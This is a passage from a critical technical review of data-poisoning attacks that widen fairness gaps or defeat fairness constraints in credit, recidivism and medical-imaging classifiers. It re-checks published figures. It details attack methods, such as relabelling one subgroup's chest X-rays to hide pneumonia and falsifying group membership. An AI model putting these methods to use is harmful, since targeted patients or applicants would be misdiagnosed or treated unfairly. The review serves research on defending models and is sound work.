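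A model can reach maximal disparity while losing little accuracy only if the label and the group nearly coincide. They do in world 1 of Konstantinov and Lampert's four-profile example, where almost everyone in the larger group repays and almost everyone in the smaller one defaults. The less fair model, M4, is therefore 99% accurate even though it predicts by group alone. The label and the group are much less closely matched in all of Chan and Tong's datasets.

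The limit is also weaker for the equalised odds difference, which is 1 if either the true positive rates or the false positive rates differ completely between groups. A model can reach that with little loss of overall accuracy by refusing every qualified person in a small group, because those errors are diluted across the whole population. Chan and Tong report that their attack drove the measure to 1 in four of the 12 settings and that anchoring never did. This alone does not show that those four models predicted purely by group.

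### Losses below the limit

Some of the reported accuracy losses are too large for predicting by group to explain. A clean COMPAS model with 66% accuracy that lost 0.419 would end up at about 25%, far below the 51% in the table. The changes must be absolute rather than relative to the original accuracy, because every accuracy change on German Credit is a multiple of 0.005, which is one person in a test set of 200.

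Accuracy can fall below the group-only figure when disparity is not maximal. On German Credit, naive Bayes lost 0.410 in accuracy, but its gap rose by only 0.273. A model that gave almost everyone label 1 would be right for roughly 30% of people, which would fit that loss if the clean model was right for about 70%.

The accuracy loss for logistic regression on COMPAS is harder to explain. It would take the model from 66% to about 38%, worse than tossing a coin. To be that inaccurate with such a wide gap between groups, the model must be systematically wrong within groups, approving the riskier defendants and refusing the safer ones. The poison may have reversed the relationship the model learned between prior offences and rearrest, but Chan and Tong do not test for this.

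The figures for naive Bayes on COMPAS are probably inconsistent. Non-random anchoring reduced that model's gap by 0.088, so the clean gap was at least 0.088. The new attack added 0.776, so the poisoned gap was at least 0.864. Applied to a model's reversed predictions, Zhao and Gordon's result also gives the lowest accuracy possible with a given gap, which here is about 0.38 whichever group benefits. Adding back the loss of 0.419 gives a clean accuracy of at least 0.80, well above the roughly two thirds that clean models achieved in Solans and colleagues' experiments. A random difference between the training and test sets would be too small to explain this. The size of the loss therefore deserves little weight, although a model with such a wide gap must have lost some accuracy.

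### Smaller amounts of poison

At ε = 1, the attacker doubles the size of the training set, so a bank could discover the attack just by counting its training records. The attack could more plausibly go unnoticed at ε = 0.05 or 0.1, and the abstract describes injecting "a small fraction" of poisoned points.

Chan and Tong plot the results for smaller ε and give numbers only for ε = 1. They report that their attack usually widened the gaps more than anchoring did for most values of ε. For logistic regression and naive Bayes, their attack was generally competitive with random anchoring chosen for disparity, producing more disparity but also more errors. For decision trees and nearest neighbours, anchoring generally had little effect or made the model fairer. These comparisons rank the attacks but do not measure how much disparity an attacker can add with a few per cent of poison before accuracy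 visibly falls.

In a further experiment, they compared the full attack with a version that chooses people by their true label instead of the surrogate's prediction. The two performed similarly when ε was small, and the surrogate's advantage grew with the amount of poison. An attacker with a small budget might therefore do about as well without training a surrogate, by copying disadvantaged people who repaid and labeling the copies as defaulters, then copying advantaged people who defaulted and labeling those copies as having repaid.

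Ruiz Guinazu re-ran the Solans attack with up to 15% poison and tried an attack by Jo and colleagues, which falsifies people's recorded group membership. The second attack also had no statistically significant effect on ordinary logistic regression. This is unsurprising, because Jo and colleagues designed it to neutralise a fairness constraint, and ordinary logistic regression has none.

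## Attacks aimed at accuracy, on ordinary and fairness-constrained models

Most of the attacks described so far aim to widen a gap between groups, but an attack aimed only at reducing accuracy may also widen one. Solans and colleagues and Mehrabi and colleagues both ran such attacks for comparison and found that group gaps changed little. Chang and colleagues studied the question in more detail and also tested whether a fairness constraint protects a model. They found that constrained models lost much more accuracy than ordinary ones and that strictly constrained models could end up with wider gaps.

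### Choosing real records that do the most damage

Chang and colleagues' attacker wants to raise the model's loss on new data. The attacker knows the clean training set, the type of model and any fairness constraint, and has a pool of real records. In adversarial sampling, the attacker chooses which of these records to add to the training set, without changing their labels. In adversarial labelling, the attacker may also reverse the labels of the chosen records.

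The attack builds up the poison one record at a time while training a surrogate model. With n clean records and a poisoning ratio of ε, it repeats these steps εn times:

1. Give each record in the pool the score ε × ℓ + λ × Δ. Here ℓ is the surrogate's loss on the record, and Δ is the equalised odds difference the surrogate would have on the clean data plus εn copies of that record.
2. Add the record with the highest score to the poison.
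3. Adjust the surrogate's weights by one small gradient step that lowers its loss on the clean data and the new record.

In step 1, Chang and colleagues estimate a record's effect on the gap between groups as if the whole poison quota were εn copies of that record. They do this because the gap is not a sum of contributions from individual people.

With λ = 0, the score depends only on the loss, and the method becomes an attack that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published in 2017 against ordinary models. With a positive λ, the attacker also prefers records on which the surrogate looks unfair. This preference is still meant to lower accuracy, because a constrained learner has to close any gap in its training data and may lose accuracy doing so. Chang and colleagues mainly used λ = 100ε. They also tried training the surrogate under a fairness penalty, but that version of the attack did less damage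 on COMPAS.

### The effect on an ordinary model

Chang and colleagues attacked logistic regression on COMPAS, with race as the group attribute, and on Adult, with gender. Logistic regression is only about 67% accurate on the full COMPAS data, which leaves little room for an attack to show an effect. They therefore trained a separate classifier, kept the 60% of records with the smallest loss, and moved the rest, which they call hard examples, into the attacker's pool. Logistic regression was then 94% accurate on the records they kept.

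Each run used about 2,111 clean training records, 528 test records and a pool of 2,639 records, four fifths of which were hard examples. At ε = 0.1, the attacker added about 211 records. The table shows average accuracy and equalised odds difference over 100 runs with different random splits. The loose constraint allows a gap of up to 0.1 on the model's training data, and the exact constraint allows none.

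| Attack on COMPAS, ε = 0.1 | Ordinary | Loosely constrained | Exactly constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% / 0.21 | 94.0% / 0.11 | 87.4% / 0.07 |
| Random sampling | 94.3% / 0.19 | 92.1% / 0.08 | 84.3% / 0.13 |
| Random label flipping | 94.0% / 0.23 | 92.8% / 0.09 | 84.4% / 0.10 |
| Adversarial sampling, λ = 0 | 87.6% / 0.26 | 81.5% / 0.19 | 70.8% / 0.27 |
| Adversarial labelling, λ = 0 | 84.8% / 0.28 | 76.3% / 0.13 | 68.3% / 0.25 |
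| Adversarial sampling, λ = 100ε | not reported | 80.6% / 0.29 | 71.6% / 0.53 |
| Adversarial labelling, λ = 100ε | not reported | 77.6% / 0.28 | 70.1% / 0.55 |

Adversarial sampling lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by six points and raised its fairness gap from 0.21 to 0.26. Adversarial labelling lowered accuracy by nine points and raised the gap to 0.28. These gaps have standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.08 between runs, so two random splits of the same clean data could differ by as much.

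The average increase over 100 runs is probably real, since the standard error of the difference would be about 0.01 if the runs were independent. But an agency that trains one model on one dataset could not tell such an increase from chance. The gap varies so much partly because the smallest subgroup has only about 38 people in the test set, so one changed prediction there moves an error rate by 2.6 percentage points.

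On Adult, neither attack widened the ordinary model's gap, which went from 0.07 to 0.06 under both, although adversarial labelling lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 89.3%. Together with the comparisons by Solans and colleagues and by Mehrabi and colleagues, this suggests that poison aimed only at error is a poor way to make an ordinary model unfair. It lowers accuracy by several points, which a developer may notice, and adds little or nothing to the gap. The evidence comes from a handful of attacks on a few public datasets, so results could differ on other data.

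Removing the hard examples also limits what the COMPAS figures mean. A real agency's data would already contain such defendants, and its model would already be wrong about many of them. In the experiment, they appear only in the attacker's pool, so even an attacker who adds only genuine records adds a kind that the clean data lacks. The test set also excludes them, so the measured losses apply only to unusually predictable defendants.

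The pool also makes random label flipping a weak comparison on COMPAS. Most of the pool's records are hard examples, which the model often gets wrong. Flipping their labels often gives them the labels the model would predict, so many of the flipped records do no harm.

### How a constraint gives the attacker more influence

Constrained models did much worse. The exactly constrained model lost between 16 and 19 points of accuracy under the four adversarial attacks in the table, and at ε = 0.2 constrained models came close to the accuracy of always predicting the more common label. The study therefore does not show disparity rising in constrained models while accuracy holds, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen that something was wrong.

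This is because an equalised odds constraint compares rates, and a rate in a small subgroup depends on few records. The 2,111 clean COMPAS records include about 671 positives from the larger group but only about 152 from the smaller one. Suppose an ordinary model has a true positive rate of 0.95 in the larger group and 0.75 in the smaller one, a gap close to the 0.21 in the table. The attacker adds 211 positives from the smaller group, all of which the model misclassifies.

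This poison makes up 9% of the training set but 58% of the smaller group's positives. On the poisoned data, the model's true positive rate in that group is 114 out of 363, or 0.31. An ordinary learner can largely ignore the new records, but a constrained learner has to close the gap of 0.64 between the two groups' rates. If it can't find a rule that fits the poison, the simplest way to close the gap is to lower the larger group's rate to 0.31, which means misclassifying about 430 more of its members, or a fifth of the clean training data.

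On new, unpoisoned data, the smaller group's true positive rate is still 0.75, so the model now has a gap of 0.44 in the opposite direction. The model satisfies the constraint on the training data but is inaccurate and unfair on new data. Chang and colleagues report absolute gaps, so their figures do not show whether the gap reversed in their experiments.

The other measurements fit this account. The most effective attack took most of its poison from the smallest subgroup. On the poisoned training data, an ordinary model had a gap of 0.54, compared with 0.30 when the attacker added random records. Ordinary models got almost none of the poison right. Models with a training limit of 0.01 got about 20% of it right at ε = 0.1 and almost 40% at ε = 0.2, but became less accurate on the clean data. The larger group lost more accuracy than the smaller one under a constraint, and less without one.

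*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes the same mechanism in general terms: fairness measures can make an underrepresented group more susceptible to attack by giving it more influence on a model. The COMPAS results suggest a qualification, since the attacker put the poisoned data in the smaller group but did more harm to predictions about the larger one.

It is unclear which group that was. Chang and colleagues describe the larger group, 3,175 of the 5,278 defendants, as white. In the version of ProPublica's data that researchers usually use, 3,175 defendants are Black and 2,103 are white, so they may have swapped the two labels. A swap would not affect the size of the gaps.

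On Adult, even random label flipping defeated a strict fairness constraint. At ε = 0.1, the attacker adds about 1,540 records. High-earning women make up 2.6% of the clean training data, or about 400 people, and random flipping mislabels about 420 low-earning women as high earners, so roughly half of the subgroup's records are false. The exactly constrained model's gap rose from 0.03 to 0.24 and its accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.2%, while the ordinary model's gap rose only from 0.07 to 0.08. Labelling errors on this scale could do the same damage without an attacker.

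### When the constrained model ends up less fair

The largest gaps in the table, 0.53 and 0.55, come from attacks with λ = 100ε. These attacks are meant to lower accuracy, but they select records partly by each record's effect on a gap, so they are not a clean test of what happens when an attacker ignores the groups.

The attacks with λ = 0 are a cleaner test. They left the exactly constrained model with gaps of 0.27 and 0.25, about the same as the ordinary model's 0.26 and 0.28, so the constraint no longer protected the model but did not make it less fair either. The loosely constrained model had smaller gaps, 0.19 and 0.13, but was six to nine points less accurate than the ordinary model under the same attacks.

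Chang and colleagues conclude that poisoning can make constrained models more discriminatory than unconstrained ones. For the attacks with λ = 100ε, they compare a constrained model's gap with that of an ordinary model trained on clean data or on different poison, and don't report the ordinary model's gap on test data after the same attacks. The constrained model's gap of 0.53 is far above any they measured for ordinary models, so the conclusion probably holds on COMPAS, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

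The pattern is less regular on Adult. Adding the gap term to adversarial labelling reduced the exactly constrained model's gap from 0.27 to 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Chang and colleagues explain that the poison can outnumber whole subgroups in this dataset, so the smallest subgroup in the clean data may not be the smallest after the attack. In adversarial sampling, the attacker also runs out of suitable records, because the pool contains only enough high-earning women for an ε of about 0.077.

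### One attack with an adjustable aim

Van and colleagues built on this method so that an attacker could choose how much to harm accuracy and how much to harm fairness. Their attack scores each candidate record by

w × ℓ + (1 − w) × γ × Δ,

where w is the weight on accuracy and γ puts the loss and the gap on a similar scale. (They call the weight α, but it has nothing to do with the corruption rate.) At w = 1 the attack targets only accuracy, and at w = 0 only fairness. Chang and colleagues judged each record as if the whole poison quota consisted of it, whereas Van and colleagues measure how much the gap changes when the record joins the poison already chosen.

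Their attacker can choose real records, records from a pool with 15% of the labels reversed, or records from a pool in which each has one yes-or-no feature changed at random. They prepared COMPAS as Chang and colleagues had, including removing hard examples, but attacked support vector machines instead of logistic regression. They tested only fairness-constrained models, so their results don't show how the attack affects ordinary ones.

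The table shows results at ε = 0.1 for models constrained to a gap of at most 0.07 on their training data. The first results column is for an equalised odds constraint and the second is for a statistical parity constraint. Each gives accuracy and the corresponding gap on test data. The min-max attack, from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's 2018 paper, targets accuracy.

| Attack on COMPAS | Equalised odds constraint | Statistical parity constraint |
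|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% / 0.086 | 80.3% / 0.107 |
| Sampling, accuracy only (w = 1) | 80.0% / 0.061 | 75.7% / 0.083 |
| Sampling, fairness only (w = 0) | 83.3% / 0.164 | 77.1% / 0.109 |
| Changed features, fairness only (w = 0) | 90.4% / 0.215 | 81.6% / 0.183 |
| Min-max, accuracy only | 87.8% / 0.089 | 84.3% / 0.182 |

When Van and colleagues aimed only at accuracy, the gap narrowed under both constraints. The models made many more mistakes, but the mistakes fell more evenly on the two groups. This also differs from Chang and colleagues' result, where an attack with λ = 0 widened the gaps of constrained models. With the equalised odds constraint, aiming at fairness widened the gap, and the attack with changed features reduced accuracy the least, by 4.5 points.

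More surprisingly, accuracy rose under two attacks in the statistical parity column. The attack with changed features raised it by 1.3 points while widening the gap by 0.076. The min-max attack, which Koh and colleagues designed to make models less accurate, raised it by four points and widened the gap about as much as the first attack did. This is probably because a statistical parity constraint itself lowers accuracy. On clean data, tightening the limit from 0.12 to 0.07 lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 80.3%. Poison that makes the constraint less effective can restore some of that accuracy.

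The evidence that accuracy can improve under attack is weak, though such an improvement would give a developer even less reason to investigate than steady accuracy would. Each figure is an average of only five runs on a test set of about 528 people, and Van and colleagues give no standard deviations. The effect of the changed-feature attack also depended on the constraint. At the looser limits of 0.12 and 0.1, accuracy fell by 0.4 and 1.4 points while the gap widened.

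In Van and colleagues' experiment, sampling aimed only at accuracy lowered it by 15 points under equalised odds but by fewer than five under statistical parity. This agrees with the theoretical results of Blum and colleagues, in which equalised odds was much more vulnerable than statistical parity. Blum and colleagues found the same weakness in three other constraints: one that equalises precision between groups, one that minimises the error of the worst-served group, and parity calibration, a variant of calibration that they proposed. Ordinary calibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies, was as robust as statistical parity. However, the statistical parity model in Van and colleagues' experiment also had less accuracy to lose.

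Van and colleagues also re-tested Chang and colleagues' attacks on an exactly constrained model. The gap rose from 0.095 on clean data to 0.156 with the sampling attack and 0.136 with the labelling attack, far below the 0.53 and 0.55 that Chang and colleagues had reported. This is not necessarily a failed replication, because the re-test does not appear to cover the attack behind those larger gaps. The procedure Van and colleagues describe trains the surrogate under a fairness penalty, and Chang and colleagues had reported gaps of 0.25 and 0.13 for that version.

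### Making an unfair model look fair

An attacker can also defeat a fairness constraint without lowering accuracy. In *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022) asked how little of the training data an attacker must change to make a constrained learner choose a particular model. Their attacker can change labels and recorded group membership but no other feature. Unlike the attacks with λ = 0 or w = 1, this one targets fairness.

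A fairness-constrained learner picks the most accurate model among those that look fair on its training data. This usually excludes the most accurate model overall, because that model has a fairness gap between groups. If the attacker can make the gap measured on the training data disappear, the learner will pick that model.

The bank with 200 applicants from the first section shows how few changes this can take. Suppose its most accurate available model approves 54 of the 60 good borrowers in group A and 40 of the 50 in group B. The true positive rates are 0.90 and 0.80, so an equal opportunity constraint would rule the model out. The attacker records three of the ten good borrowers whom the model refuses in group B as members of group A, altering 1.5% of the records and no labels. The rates now appear to be 54/63 and 40/47, or 0.857 and 0.851. The apparent gap has shrunk from 0.10 to less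 than 0.01, although the model's decisions are the same.

The general formula for the number of changes is

|p × s − q × r| / max(p + r, q + s),

where p and q are the numbers of positives in one group that the model refuses and approves, and r and s are the same numbers in the other group. For the bank, this is |10 × 54 − 40 × 6| / 94, or about 3.2. The number rises with the model's true gap and with the number of positives in whichever group has fewer. Small groups are therefore cheap to attack here as well.

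Jo and colleagues proved that no attacker limited to changing labels and group membership can succeed with fewer changes if the target is the single most accurate model. To get the learner to choose a different model, the attacker may first have to change labels so that this model becomes the most accurate, and then change group membership so that it looks fair. The proof assumes that the learner has unlimited data, can find the best model exactly, and does not use group membership as an input.

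Jo and colleagues applied the group-changing attack to a finite synthetic dataset. Altering 3.2% of the data made three fair learners significantly unfair, including two designed to withstand corrupted data. The attack did at least as well as random changes to labels, groups or both, and as Chang and colleagues' adversarial sampling.

Unlike the others, this attack does not make a model less fair than it would have been without a fairness constraint. If it succeeds completely, it cancels the constraint's benefit, and the developer gets the model that ordinary loss minimisation would have produced.

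### Disparity without an accuracy cost on real data

Ruiz Guinazu tested this attack and the Solans attack on two kinds of constrained logistic regression. Both limit the statistical association between group membership and the model's prediction. The first, from Zafar and colleagues, represents the prediction by each person's signed distance from the decision boundary. The second, a maximum-entropy model from Vancompernolle and colleagues, uses the predicted probability. The experiments used the five datasets described earlier and five-fold cross-validation.

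Under the Solans attack, the Zafar model's average gap in selection rates rose from about 0.074 on clean data to 0.215 at the highest poison level, 15%, while its accuracy stayed flat or improved slightly. The maximum-entropy model had an average gap of only 0.063 at the same poison level, but its accuracy fell, most clearly on the law school data, where it dropped from about 80% to 73%. Statistical tests on the size of the gap favoured the maximum-entropy model at every poison level, but the two models' accuracies did not differ significantly.

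One possible reason is that the Zafar model's constraint uses distance from the boundary, which has no upper limit. A poisoned record at a distance of 30 counts as much as 30 records at a distance of 1, so a few extreme records could offset a real association between group and prediction. A probability lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much any one record can contribute. Ruiz Guinazu did not test this explanation.

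The Zafar result is the clearest case in these studies of a constrained model becoming less fair on real data with no visible loss of accuracy. On clean data, ordinary logistic regression models had an average gap of about 0.23 across the same five datasets and an average accuracy of about 80%, against 78% for the Zafar models. Even at its worst, the poisoned Zafar model was therefore about as unfair as an ordinary model trained on clean data. The attack seems to have undone the constraint, which would also explain why accuracy did not fall.

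Jo and colleagues' attack had a similar effect on the maximum-entropy model. Under the tightest constraint, the average gap rose from 0.063 to 0.187, and accuracy tended to rise slightly. Under the loosest constraint, the gap rose by only 0.044, because the clean model already had a larger gap, leaving less protection for the attacker to remove. Neither constrained model was consistently more robust to this attack.

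The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. On the bank marketing data, for example, the Solans attack moved the maximum-entropy model's signed gap from about −0.15 to +0.09, reversing which group the model favoured. The amount of poison in the Solans experiments is unclear, but this matters less for comparing the two constrained models, because both faced the same attack settings and data splits.

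## Poisoning the labels of one group: chest X-rays and other subgroups

Most of the models attacked so far draw a single boundary through a table of personal data. A deep neural network trained on images is more flexible and can learn a different rule for one group of patients, so an attacker may only need to falsify that group's labels, without any optimisation. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested this on chest X-rays in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They report that the attack makes a model miss pneumonia in the targeted group without affecting its overall performance, and they call the attack undetectable.

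### Changing "pneumonia" to "no finding"

The experiments used 26,684 frontal X-rays from a public pneumonia-detection challenge run by the radiology society RSNA. In each experiment, Kulkarni and colleagues picked one group of patients and changed a randomly chosen fraction r of its positive labels from "pneumonia" to "no finding". They left the images and all other labels unchanged. They targeted 17 groups (two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age) and set r to 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100%.

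For each setting they trained DenseNet121, a standard image-recognition network pretrained on everyday photographs. They used five-fold cross-validation, which repeats the experiment with five different test sets. Each run had about 18,500 training images, 2,700 validation images and 5,500 test images. They added false labels to the training and validation sets and left the test labels unchanged.

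This attacker needs access only to the labels. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest the false labels could come from biased labelling software or from someone who tampers with a finished dataset. If the dataset doesn't record sex or age, the attacker can estimate them from the images with another model.

The attack changes few labels when the group is small. The corruption rate α is r times the share of the training set that is both in the group and positive. Suppose a fifth of the X-rays in every group show pneumonia. Flipping every positive label among patients aged 0 to 20 then changes about 210 labels, or 1.2% of the training set. Flipping every positive label among women changes about 1,600, or 8.7%.

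The main outcome is the false negative rate, the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model classifies as not having it. This rate is one minus the true positive rate, so the gap in false negative rates between two groups equals the equal opportunity difference. Kulkarni and colleagues compare each group with all patients, including the group itself, which gives a smaller gap than comparing it with only the patients outside the group.

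### The vulnerability score

Kulkarni and colleagues show the false negative rates themselves in plots and summarise them with a vulnerability score, ν. They fit a logistic curve,

y ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−(a + νr))),

where y is the difference between the group's false negative rate and the overall rate, r is the fraction of labels flipped, and a is a constant. The score ν measures how steeply the curve rises with r. A positive score means that the group does worse relative to the overall rate as the attacker flips more labels, and a negative score means that it does relatively better.

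The score is a slope, so a hospital cannot use it to work out how many cases the model will miss. It probably does not even reflect the size of the gap. The fitting method described in the paper requires y to lie between 0 and 1, but y is a difference between two rates and can be negative. When the attack targeted women, the score was 3.91 for women and exactly −3.91 for men. The scores for the two groups were also equal and opposite on two external datasets.

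Gaps of different sizes would not produce this symmetry. Men make up 59% of the test images, so if women's false negative rate is 0.10 above the overall rate, men's is only about 0.07 below it. The scores would match exactly if y were 1 when a group's rate is above the overall rate and 0 otherwise, because one sex must be above whenever the other is below. Then a group 0.02 above the overall rate and a group 0.60 above it would both have a y of 1.

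The few gaps that Kulkarni and colleagues give as numbers show how much this matters. Patients aged 0 to 20 have the highest vulnerability score of any age band, 3.85. Yet when the attacker flipped half of their positive pneumonia labels, the model still missed pneumonia less often in this group than average, with a false negative rate 0.04 below the overall rate. When the attacker flipped three quarters, the group's rate was 0.05 above the overall rate.

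The score can also be low when the harm is large. Kulkarni and colleagues note that the score for patients over 80 is only 0.89, even though their average false negative rate differs greatly from the overall rate. They exclude this group from their conclusions because it has only about 50 test images per run.

### The most and least affected groups

The table gives the scores for the targeted group on the original RSNA data, leaving out patients over 80.

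| Age | Both sexes | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | – | 3.59 | 3.91 |
| 0–20 | 3.85 | 3.16 | −0.18 |
| 20–40 | 3.11 | 2.19 | 1.24 |
| 40–60 | 0.94 | 2.22 | 2.30 |
| 60–80 | 2.54 | 2.17 | 2.72 |

By this measure, women are slightly more vulnerable than men, and the youngest patients are the most vulnerable age group. Among groups defined by both sex and age, males aged 0 to 20 are the most vulnerable and females of the same age are the least.

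The score of −0.18 is weak evidence that young female patients are safe. Kulkarni and colleagues report that the attack reduced performance in every group they targeted. A test set contains about 137 X-rays of female patients under 20. If a fifth show pneumonia, one extra missed case among those 27 raises the false negative rate by almost four percentage points. The group's rate may also have been above the overall rate before the attack, which would leave little room for a score based on direction to rise.

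The harm often spread to similar patients. When Kulkarni and colleagues targeted males aged 0 to 20, females of that age scored 2.45. When they targeted the young females, the young males scored 1.99, although the females themselves scored −0.18. Poisoning the labels of women aged 60 to 80 gave women aged 40 to 60 a score of 1.76. A network that cannot easily distinguish a 58-year-old's lungs from a 62-year-old's will apply what it learned from the false labels to both.

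The spill-over scores are another reason not to read ν as an amount of harm. Patients aged 40 to 60 scored 0.94 when the attacker flipped their own labels, but 1.74 when the attacker flipped those of patients aged 60 to 80. False labels on other people's X-rays are unlikely to have harmed them more than false labels on their own. The lower score may instead have arisen because their rate passed the overall rate after only a few of their own labels were flipped, so the curve changed little after that.

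### X-rays from other hospitals

Kulkarni and colleagues then tested the poisoned models on CheXpert (191,023 usable images) and MIMIC (230,711), two larger X-ray collections not used in training. Because these datasets use different disease labels, the researchers counted an image as positive if it was labeled as pneumonia, consolidation or lung opacity.

The direction of the harm was mostly the same on CheXpert and MIMIC as on the original RSNA data. Women's score was 3.91 on RSNA, 3.18 on CheXpert and 3.12 on MIMIC. For patients aged 60 to 80, the scores were 2.54, 2.45 and 2.41, even though this group makes up less than a quarter of the RSNA images and around 40% of the other two collections.

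The effect on the youngest patients did not transfer to CheXpert (a score of −0.87) or MIMIC (−0.08). Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this to a lack of children in those datasets. Both contain some images from patients aged 0 to 20 (1,702 in CheXpert and 1,489 in MIMIC), but these presumably come from young adults, whose X-rays resemble those of patients aged 20 to 40.

Transfer also depends on the measure. The false omission rate is the share of patients cleared by the model who have pneumonia. For patients aged 60 to 80, the score on this measure was 2.06 on the RSNA data but −1.83 on CheXpert and −0.43 on MIMIC. The false omission rate depends on how common the disease is as well as on the model's errors, so it may behave differently in a hospital where more patients have pneumonia.

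### How far the attack is undetectable

In their conference slides, Kulkarni and colleagues tie "undetectability" to selectivity, meaning that the attack harms the targeted group without harming the model as a whole. They did not ask anyone to look for the attack. Their score can't show that the attack is selective either, because it measures only the difference between the group's rate and the overall rate, and that difference can grow while both rates rise.

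The overall false negative rate must rise if the targeted group's rate rises and no other group's falls. The overall increase equals the targeted group's increase multiplied by its share of all positive patients. Suppose every group starts with a false negative rate of 0.20, the attack raises the targeted group's rate to 0.70, and a fifth of the patients in each group have pneumonia. The shares below come from the RSNA test sets.

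| Targeted group | Share of patients | Overall false negative rate after | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–20 | 7.5% | 0.24 | 0.8 points |
| Aged 60–80 | 23% | 0.31 | 2.3 points |
| Women | 41% | 0.41 | 4.1 points |

A hospital could easily overlook the change in the first row, which shows the dilution described earlier. The change in the last row would be much harder to overlook, because the model misses twice as many cases of pneumonia as before. If the model also raises fewer false alarms in the targeted group, accuracy falls by less, but the overall false negative rate is no lower. It is therefore plausible that the attack leaves overall performance intact when the targeted group is small, but this cannot be true for a large group unless the harm to it is slight.

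The arithmetic assumes the hospital has correct labels. Kulkarni and colleagues also poisoned the validation set, so missing a mislabelled patient's pneumonia counts there as a correct decision. A developer who checked only that set could see good performance in every row of the table. But at r = 1 the targeted group would have no recorded cases of pneumonia, which counting cases by age or sex would reveal.

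Kulkarni and colleagues also warn that the AUC can mask bias. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive patient a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. In their results, it did not follow the same pattern as the false negative rates. For example, if poisoning lowers every woman's score by the same amount, the AUC among women stays the same because their ranking does not change, but more women with pneumonia fall below the threshold for a diagnosis.

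### Raw error rates from mammograms

A later experiment reports the raw rates that a vulnerability score omits. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 192,090 mammograms to classify breast tissue as dense or not dense. They altered the labels much as an attacker would, but to simulate systematic labelling mistakes. They grouped the images by scanner manufacturer rather than by demographic group.

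In each experiment, the researchers chose one manufacturer and relabelled 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories as not dense. They set the decision threshold so that 10% of the negative images in the validation set would be false positives. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels biased in the same way as the training data. The overall rates in the table are calculated from their results and the number of dense images from each manufacturer. On clean data, the overall true positive rate is 0.915.

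| Mislabelled scanner | Share of images | Group's true positive rate: clean data | Correct validation labels: group / overall | Biased validation labels: group / overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 / 0.909 | 0.728 / 0.905 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 / 0.903 | 0.726 / 0.887 |
| Hologic | 89% | 0.915 | 0.898 / 0.903 | 0.518 / 0.552 |

The Fujifilm row clearly shows a gap opening while accuracy holds. With correct validation labels, the group's true positive rate fell by 17 percentage points, and the gap between its rate and that of the Hologic images grew from 0.008 to 0.164. By the same kind of calculation, overall accuracy fell by only about 0.4 points. The relabelling affected about 680 images, or 0.35% of the dataset, assuming the affected patients had a typical number of images each.

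In the Hologic row, the mislabelled group makes up most of the data. Its true positive rate barely changed when the validation labels were correct, but fell to 0.518 when they were biased, and the overall rate fell almost as far. The biased labels counted many of the dense images as negatives, so the threshold had to rise to keep the apparent false positive rate at 10%. Anyone with a correctly labelled test set would see harm on this scale.

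In the X-ray study, Kulkarni and colleagues chose their threshold with Youden's J statistic, which maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, but they do not specify which labels they used. If they used the poisoned validation set, some of the harm may come from a badly placed threshold rather than from what the network learned. A hospital could then undo part of that harm, particularly for large groups, by resetting the threshold on trustworthy labels.

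### When a model cannot tell the groups apart

Stanley and colleagues' scanner groups were unusually easy to tell apart, since a network could identify the manufacturer from the image with an AUC of 1.00. For comparison, they randomly assigned the images to three artificial groups, which no model could distinguish, and mislabelled one of them. With correct validation labels, the true positive rate in that group fell only from 0.916 to 0.910. With biased validation labels, it fell to about 0.83 in all three groups, so the mislabelling lowered performance without creating a gap between them.

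*The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) had found the same dependence across several medical datasets. Each test changed 25% of one group's positive labels to negative and compared ten models trained on these labels with ten trained on clean ones. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the AUC for identifying the group was below 0.9. Above that level, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy the easier it was to identify, while the other group mostly kept its performance. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) explains both findings the same way: when the groups look alike, the mislabelled patients benefit from everyone else's correct labels.

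Removing information about group membership should therefore limit the gap an attacker can create. Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (*Towards Fair Medical AI*, 2025) tested this on lung scans from a cancer screening trial. They used a published model that summarises each scan as 1,408 numbers, from which a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex with 99.4% accuracy. They then trained a second network to re-encode the numbers so that sex and age were harder to recover, which reduced the accuracy for sex to 64.7%.

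Zheng and colleagues then flipped the cancer labels of one sex at rates from 0 to 100%. With the original numbers, the equal opportunity difference for one-year cancer prediction rose close to 1 as they flipped more of the men's labels. With the re-encoded numbers, it never exceeded 0.046. The pattern was similar when they flipped women's labels and when they predicted cancer over two years.

The attack may have done harm even if the gap is small, because a model that cannot distinguish men from women may become equally bad at detecting cancer in both. Both versions predicted one-year cancer with 98.6% accuracy on clean data, but Zheng and colleagues do not report accuracy after the attack. Few people in a screening trial develop cancer within a year, so a model that predicted no cancer for anyone would be highly accurate and have an equal opportunity difference of 0.

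The large gap with the original numbers is also poor evidence that accuracy can hold. Zheng and colleagues describe flipping labels at random, apparently in both directions. At 100%, almost every man without cancer would then be labelled as having it. A model that learned these labels would be wrong about most men, and the fall in overall accuracy would be obvious.

### Targeting any recognisable cluster

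An attacker can target any set of similar examples, not only a group defined by age or sex. Jagielski and colleagues attacked subpopulations of this kind in the experiments on photographs and faces described earlier. Unlike in attacks that use a trigger, the attacker does not have to alter inputs after training.

Jagielski and colleagues tested two ways to choose the subpopulation. FeatureMatch selects everyone with certain recorded characteristics, such as a given race, gender and level of education. In ClusterMatch, which doesn't require these records, the attacker trains a surrogate model on other data from the same source and clusters the examples by how the model's internal layers represent them.

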